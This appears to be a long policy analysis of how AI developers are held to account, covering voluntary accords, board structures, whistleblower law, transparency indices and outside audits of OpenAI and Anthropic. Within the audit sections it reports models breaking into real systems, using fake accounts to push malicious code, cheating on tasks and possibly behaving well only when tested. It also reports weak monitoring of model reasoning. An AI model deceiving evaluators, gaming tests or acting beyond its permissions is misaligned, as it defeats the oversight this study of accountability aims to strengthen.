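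The signatories disagreed little in public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had been pressing for slower development, both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as an achievement in itself, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

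Critics objected mainly to how much the pact leaves to the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argued that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks. Pascal thought that competition was driving developers to make unsafe decisions while the public bore the consequences.

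Londono and Wheeler could both be right. The measures in the accord are sensible, and a board that took them seriously would learn more about its company's models, but the accord sets no consequence for failing to do so.

There is little sign that the companies have implemented the accord. Deutscher pointed out that the signatories already had several of the controls in place, so finding those controls later would not show that the accord had worked. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person safety committee. More than five weeks after the signing, Desai was still urging the signatories to set minimum qualifications for auditors. The progress Desai could cite came from the auditing trade. The American accountants' professional body and the start-up AIUC had announced a joint service that combines a standard security audit with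 technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

### What makes a promise checkable

Wang and colleagues want future promises to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a firm had met it. They also want promises to fit the firm's place in the supply chain, so that a company without models of its own doesn't promise to guard their weights. And they suggest that each firm report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it has done about each promise. The actual commitments could have been written in that spirit without becoming much longer:

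| What firms promised | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| To empower trust and safety teams (2023) | Publish the team's budget and state which releases it can block |
| To be open about how they carry out their safety promises (2024) | Publish the results of safety tests no later than the day of release |
| To use an independent auditor (2026) | Publish the auditor's name, its other business with the firm, and what it did not examine |

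Being easy to check also gives a firm a reason to keep its word. Suppose that breaking a promise saves a firm *s*, that exposure would cost it *L* in lost business, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. A firm that cares only about money keeps the promise if:

*p × L > s*

If skipping a set of tests saves $2 million and exposure would cost $10 million, the firm will run the tests only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. With a promise as vague as "robust internal controls", the chance is close to zero, because nobody could prove a breach. If the promise includes a publication date, the chance is close to 100%. The size of the loss also matters. If customers seldom leave, even certain exposure may cost the firm less than it saves by skipping the tests.

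Some promises can't be checked in public without doing harm. For example, a firm shouldn't publish the details of how it protects its model weights, but it could let an auditor inspect those protections and publish the auditor's conclusion. It could also describe its security in general terms, as a few firms have. Checking also costs money, and Desai warns that very expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers. A start-up with a narrow model could reasonably promise less than OpenAI does.

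Firms are also most tempted to withdraw precise promises, because everyone can see when such a promise starts to constrain the firm. A firm could guard against this by promising to give three months' notice before loosening a safety rule, and never to loosen one for a model it has already begun to test. OpenAI has promised to announce any loosening, but it has not set a notice period.

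## Can boards and employees hold an AI firm to account from inside?

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on company boards to ensure that managers fix the problems auditors find. Directors are well placed to do this because they can see confidential documents and question or replace the chief executive. In Bovens's terms, the board is the forum and the managers are the actors. But directors usually want the company to make money too.

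Suppose a developer's safety team asks for two more months of testing before a release, and the delay would cost $500 million in sales. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who will want a very good reason to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Their directors could approve the delay without wronging the shareholders, but they could also refuse it. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake (usually 2%) can sue over how directors strike the balance, so members of the public can't challenge the decision on those grounds.

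### OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust

Both companies have therefore created a second body that is meant to care more about the public than about profit.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Second body | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who chooses its members? | Its existing directors | Its existing trustees |
| Power over the company's board | Appoints all the directors and can remove them | Elects some of the directors |
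| Can it block a release? | Yes, through its Safety and Security Committee | Not directly |
| Known use | Two formal requests to delay a model | Several appointments to the board |

The Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI in the company's October 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares with the right to appoint directors, so its control does not depend on the size of that stake.

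The weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors are supervising themselves when they supervise the company. Nine of the 11, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sit on the company's board, an overlap that critics complain about in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page. The other two directors are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

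Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic planned for them to elect a growing proportion of the board and eventually a majority. They could then replace directors who kept putting sales ahead of safety, but only after the directors had made those decisions. The founders also have their own special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that this share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

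Little is public about how either body behaves in practice. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that his committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said there had been no pushback. The public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long.

### The agreement with California

American states supervise charities, so OpenAI's nonprofit needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October, lists what the company offered in return.

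Under the main safety term, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) benefits all of humanity. In the earlier example, the directors would have to ignore the $500 million. The safety committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

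The attorney general can take OpenAI to court over these promises, unlike those in the White House accord. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a weakening of its own special shares. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the plan. Delaware obtained similar terms, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

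But an attorney general who was notified of a change and disliked it would still have to persuade a judge to stop it. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, and worried employees or customers have no right under it to enforce it, because its only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. The rule against considering profit is also hard to police, because directors who approved a model early to please investors could record that they thought it was safe.

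Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticised the restructuring, checked OpenAI against each term that September. It found that OpenAI appeared to be keeping most of them, but listed three as potentially broken: the rule to consider only the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It found no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. The coalition used public information, and the attorney general can ask for more. His office is investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

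### Why employees matter

A board learns about safety mostly from the managers it is supposed to supervise, while the staff who run the tests may know about a problem months earlier. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives well before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), which describes a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress citing *The New York Times*. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee, which could have stopped a release, knew about earlier failures.

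Employees also have a lot to lose by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough. Those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

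### Legal protection for those who speak out

SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, has partly filled this gap since it took effect in January 2026. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
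| Who is covered? | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What may they report? | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with serious dangers |
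| To whom? | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |
| What remedy? | A lawsuit, with emergency court orders and legal fees | Remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

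SB 53 makes it fairly easy to bring a case. An employee need only show that their report contributed to their dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors of reports at least quarterly. This should help keep warnings from stopping with executives.

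SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It would not cover a salesperson who learned that a colleague had faked a safety test. The salesperson would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Contractors, who do some of the testing at AI firms, are not covered by SB 53 either.

EU law protects more people and lets them go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use it, but European law would probably do little to help her if an American employer then fired her. Grassley's bill would protect her, but if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

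### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in independently.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Constantin says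 that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside safety group.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied leaking details of a new model design to the press and said they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been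 working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that board members knew about the work.

OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers said the company was still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. Someone with access to the policies and their dates could probably settle that disagreement. Outsiders would find it harder to learn what the Signal messages contained, some of which may no longer exist, or whether colleagues did the same things without losing their jobs. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer.

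SB 53 may be of little help to the three researchers. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so the law does not protect employees who tell them about a danger. The researchers also describe their contact with outsiders as ordinary work, not whistleblowing. This leaves a gap in protection for employees whose job is to help outside evaluators. Evaluators need frank answers, but the company decides afterwards whether an employee said too much.

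A company has good reasons to control what its staff share, since a leaked model design could help a competitor or a thief. But dismissing people without a public explanation can frighten their colleagues, even if the dismissals were justified, because they cannot tell which conduct to avoid. OpenAI's safety committee could examine the evidence in confidence and publish its conclusion, which would protect the secrets and still give staff an answer.

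OpenAI kept working with METR, though the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal to end that work. On 16 November it announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its safety work from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

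### Do internal bodies fail under pressure?

Sceptics say that a board or committee will give way when the most money is at stake, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a high price. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Although staff can help a board find problems, their threat to leave helped overturn this decision.

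Two years later, in Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly counters this claim. A committee is more likely to succeed in delaying one model than in dismissing a chief executive, because a delay is a much smaller step and threatens few people's jobs or shares. But the lack of pushback could also mean that the delays did OpenAI's business little harm.

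Anthropic's record is also mixed. In February 2026 it gave up federal business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which shows that a company can accept a large loss on principle. But its chief executive led that refusal, so it isn't evidence that the Trust works. The same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a dangerous model even if its competitors did not, and the Trust did not prevent this.

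The pressure is likely to grow as AI firms go public. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and OpenAI reportedly plans to do so in 2027 or sooner. Once a company's shares trade publicly, delaying a model can reduce the value of employees' savings within hours. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the safety committee's rights will remain in force after the sale.

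Christiano, who joined the safety committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

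## Can outsiders check what AI firms say?

Christiano wants AI developers to be judged by what outsiders can verify. This is difficult because developers produce most of the evidence about themselves. They run the safety tests, decide which results to publish and write the summary that most people read. An outsider who doubts the summary can search it for gaps, but learning much more requires someone to examine the firm's records or test its models independently.

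### System cards and risk reports

A system card describes one model at the time of its release, while a risk report covers the models a developer is running, including those that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. The report runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers three dangers: models that act against their developer's intentions, AI that speeds up AI research, and AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons.

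Many results in documents such as system cards depend on the developer's judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested which dangerous tasks the model could do, but the model sometimes refused to try. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task if it had tried.

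Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 20 and refuses the other 50. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes, which gives a score of 80%. Counting them as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 60%. OpenAI's method is the cautious one, because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it. But a reader who compared its 80% with the 30% reported by a firm that counts refusals as failures could conclude that OpenAI's model was far more dangerous, even though the two models had behaved identically.

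The same card reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may be defensible, but complains that the card doesn't distinguish them from technical matters, so readers can't easily dispute them. The proposed remedy is a public list, kept by the EU's AI Office, of the points where developers have to make such decisions. Each developer would state what it decided at each point.

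### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much developers disclose. The first edition of their index, released in October 2023, divides transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Of the indicators, 32 concern what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use.

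The researchers chose ten developers and took the flagship model of each, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI. They searched public documents for evidence on every indicator and gave each developer one point for every indicator it satisfied. Before publishing, they sent each developer its scores and let it object. All ten replied, and eight disputed some of the scores.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
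| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Source of the evidence | Public documents | Reports that developers wrote for the index | Developers' reports for seven firms, the researchers' own search for six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |

In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta came top and Amazon came last. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave IBM 95, the highest score so far, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may have scored well because business buyers ask more questions before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues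 suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

The average score rose by 21 points in 2024 and then fell by 17 in 2025, but part of each change came from how the researchers scored firms. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Developers released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, adding questions about how firms obtain data and how people use the models. They also scored some firms for the first time, including xAI, and had to search for evidence themselves on six firms, including Anthropic and Mistral. Firms that write their own reports score considerably higher because they can add missing information as they write.

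A firm's score could therefore fall because it disclosed less, because the questions changed or because it didn't fill in the form. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Still, comparing firms within one edition is safer than comparing scores across years.

A high score also doesn't mean a model is safe. A developer could get full marks on risk by publishing detailed results of tests that its model had failed. Each indicator counts equally, so disclosing a model's energy use adds as much to the score as letting outsiders test it for dangerous abilities.

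The weakest areas have changed little. In 2023 developers averaged 11% for openness about the impact of their models, the lowest of the 23 topics. No developer told users how to seek redress for harm. In 2025 the least open areas were training data, training compute, and the use and impact of models after release. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a model solved the problems in a test or had already seen them.

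### Information on effects after release

The public learns about harm from AI mostly through journalists. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* gives the example of hospital transcription tools that invented whole sentences. It argues that developers should collect and share such information themselves, because they can see how their models behave across many products. This would help firms and users find and reduce harms, give lawmakers better evidence, make people more aware of the benefits, and lead to common standards for documentation.

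The Partnership on AI praises Anthropic and Meta for making a start. Anthropic publishes anonymised data on how people use Claude, so that economists can study its effects on work, and Meta has studied the carbon footprint of its models. This work is useful, but it doesn't cover harm to users. The patient on warfarin would want to know how many other people received the same bad advice and what happened to them. The developer may not know either, since it sees only the questions and answers. The pharmacy knows which of its customers went to hospital, which is why the Partnership on AI wants app builders and others to share what they know as well.

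### Why disclosure is not enough

A published statement can be true and still leave out important information. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the confidential version, where it admitted that it might plausibly have passed that mark overall. METR, the evaluation non-profit, had access to the private figures and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of them, which is consistent with the public statement but closer to two than most of its readers would have guessed.

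Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that firms' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to cleanly confirm or refute. Firms do publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made a model behave better or only taught it to do well on the tests.

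Even a clear and important disclosure may go unnoticed. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its August report disclosed that for 11 months, until April 2026, these filters had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report, but most press coverage led with the company's rating of misalignment risk, and very few people asked Anthropic to explain the failure.

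### How a third-party audit works

Auditors can see evidence that the public can't. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed that an outsider check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which the public often can't tell from published information. Some audits examine only a single model or claim, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole. The broader scope matters because a developer's released models could all pass their tests while its staff used a riskier one internally.

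*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Stating an audit's level would let readers judge how far to trust it, since "independently audited" could otherwise describe either extreme.

METR's recent work at Anthropic illustrates how much depends on access:

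| Work | What METR could use | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5 before release, June 2026 | The model, through an API, and a little extra information | The model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks |
| Review of the case on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Whether the argument was convincing, taking the reported facts as given |
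| Assessment of research speed, August to October 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff | Its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving |

For the June test, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

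Anthropic has since widened METR's access. After promising in the September accord to use outside evaluators, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

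An outside check can expose problems before the auditor finds anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering records to send to METR in August, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

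### What makes an auditor independent

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules are sensible but miss some conflicts of interest. One of Anthropic's chosen evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in Claude's reputation.

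Personal ties are harder to avoid because few people have the skills to do this work, and many of them know each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no such power over its supervisors.

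These criticisms are fair up to a point, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In spring 2026, it found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). METR reviewed both the existing text and the revisions it expected Anthropic to make in response. An evaluator with friends at a company can still be honest, but outsiders have less reason to assume so.

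Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the quality of an investigation, and a firm would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The Transparency Index is a modest example. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this, said that it had finalised the scores beforehand, and had a colleague review his work. Anyone who still suspects that Google's score was too generous can check the indicators.

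### Lessons from financial auditing

Outside auditors have checked company accounts for well over a century, and this system has some advantages over AI auditing. The law requires listed companies to have an audit, and auditors need a licence, follow detailed standards and have their own work inspected. An AI developer, by contrast, can choose whether to invite an evaluator and what the evaluator may see.

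Financial auditing has failed badly, partly because the company under audit pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI auditing has no equivalent of the inspection body or the ban.

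The German payments company Wirecard failed in 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard said it held there. An outside evaluator who reads only an AI developer's own report is in a similar position, able to notice weak arguments but unable to tell whether the facts reported are true.

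There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors changes what they report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

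AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose who audits each one. The rechecking would be harder to copy, because two honest experts may examine the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas anyone with the right equipment can remeasure smoke from a chimney. The experiment also changed several things at once, so the effect of the central fund alone is unknown.

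### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report claimed that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. This was the report's hardest claim to check. Anthropic called the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It argued that the models probably can't do much that is dangerous without somebody noticing, that the misbehaviour it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour it has missed is unlikely. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, Anthropic argued, monitoring and security would probably stop it. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent.

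METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They had begun before Anthropic offered METR wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion.

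Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter more than the rating itself, because they help readers judge whether the risk will stay low. Anthropic's models are improving quickly, so a risk that is low because of what they can't yet do may not stay low for long. Good safeguards would probably keep it low for longer.

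The review also revealed that Anthropic had left some examples in the private version of the risk report out of the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An ordinary reader of the risk report could not have known this. The public can now learn of the difference from the review, but has to take METR's word for how serious it is.

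Two more METR assessments followed on 5 November, both about AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had much more access. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. METR had learned more than in October but could show the public less of what it had learned, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers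 had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Testing models from outside

Outsiders can test a model without seeing the firm's records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, often does this before release if the developer agrees. Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, as Martino Lena points out, and days later Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators.

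Suppose AISI asks a model to break into a simulated company network, and the model succeeds at every attempt. A developer can't provide this kind of independent confirmation itself. But Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests normally run without the safeguards that come with released models. The result would therefore be good evidence of what the model can do, but little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

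Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. While AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models could have been trained better, or they could have recognised that they were being tested. Better training should also improve their behaviour in ordinary use, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere.

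A public tracker can compare models from many developers by giving them all the same test. For example, a tracker that counts how often AI agents cheat on a set of tasks might find that one developer's best model cheats in 5% of runs and its cheapest model in 60%. A business could use these figures directly to choose an agent, but they differ too much to support a general verdict on whether the developer is careful. Real tasks may also differ from the ones in the test, and once developers know that customers look at a public score, they have a reason to train their models to do well on it.

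Institutes and trackers can test a model even if the firm would prefer not to discuss it. But these tests cannot show whether the firm ignored a warning from its staff, left its filters off for 11 months or used a more dangerous model internally. Only someone with access to the firm's records could find that out.

### Secrets, security and cost

Firms have reasonable objections to opening their records. Anthropic says that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Giving evaluators access also creates new ways to steal a model. Having them work on the company's own equipment reduces that risk because the data can stay under the company's control.

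Trade secrets are a harder problem. Anthropic said it had removed evidence from METR's November assessment to avoid helping other developers go faster. Removing it serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but could also be good for safety if AI research is already moving too fast. The facts that would best show the public how much AI is speeding up research may also help competitors speed up their own.

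METR's agreement with Anthropic is a partial answer, because it lets METR say whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. The November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. In its earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was able to state that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Readers can at least see where evidence is missing. Where much of it is missing, a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could examine it on the public's behalf.

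AI firms' reasons for secrecy are not always convincing. In 2023, 82 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one developer, while the average developer satisfied 37. A firm could argue that publishing a fact would harm it even if the same disclosure was harmless for another company, but this is hard to believe for 45 indicators, the difference between the two figures.

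Limited resources are a problem for evaluators as well as firms. The 2025 index took its researchers a year. AI agents helped them search for information, but people still had to review everything the agents found. A thorough audit of a large developer would take far more resources, and a start-up with a narrow model could not afford one. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of their reviews. A start-up could begin with a short check of a few important promises, while a company whose models have broken into real systems should expect something closer to continuous inspection.

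Homewood and colleagues also mention damage to a firm's reputation. A developer that lets an evaluator in may look worse than a competitor that doesn't, because the public hears only about the first firm's faults. Anthropic has had some experience of this, since much of the criticism of its risk reports relies on evidence it chose to share. Cotra wants industry-wide safety standards, which would remove the advantage of secrecy. For now, a firm worried about what an evaluator might find can decline to invite one, unless the law requires it to.

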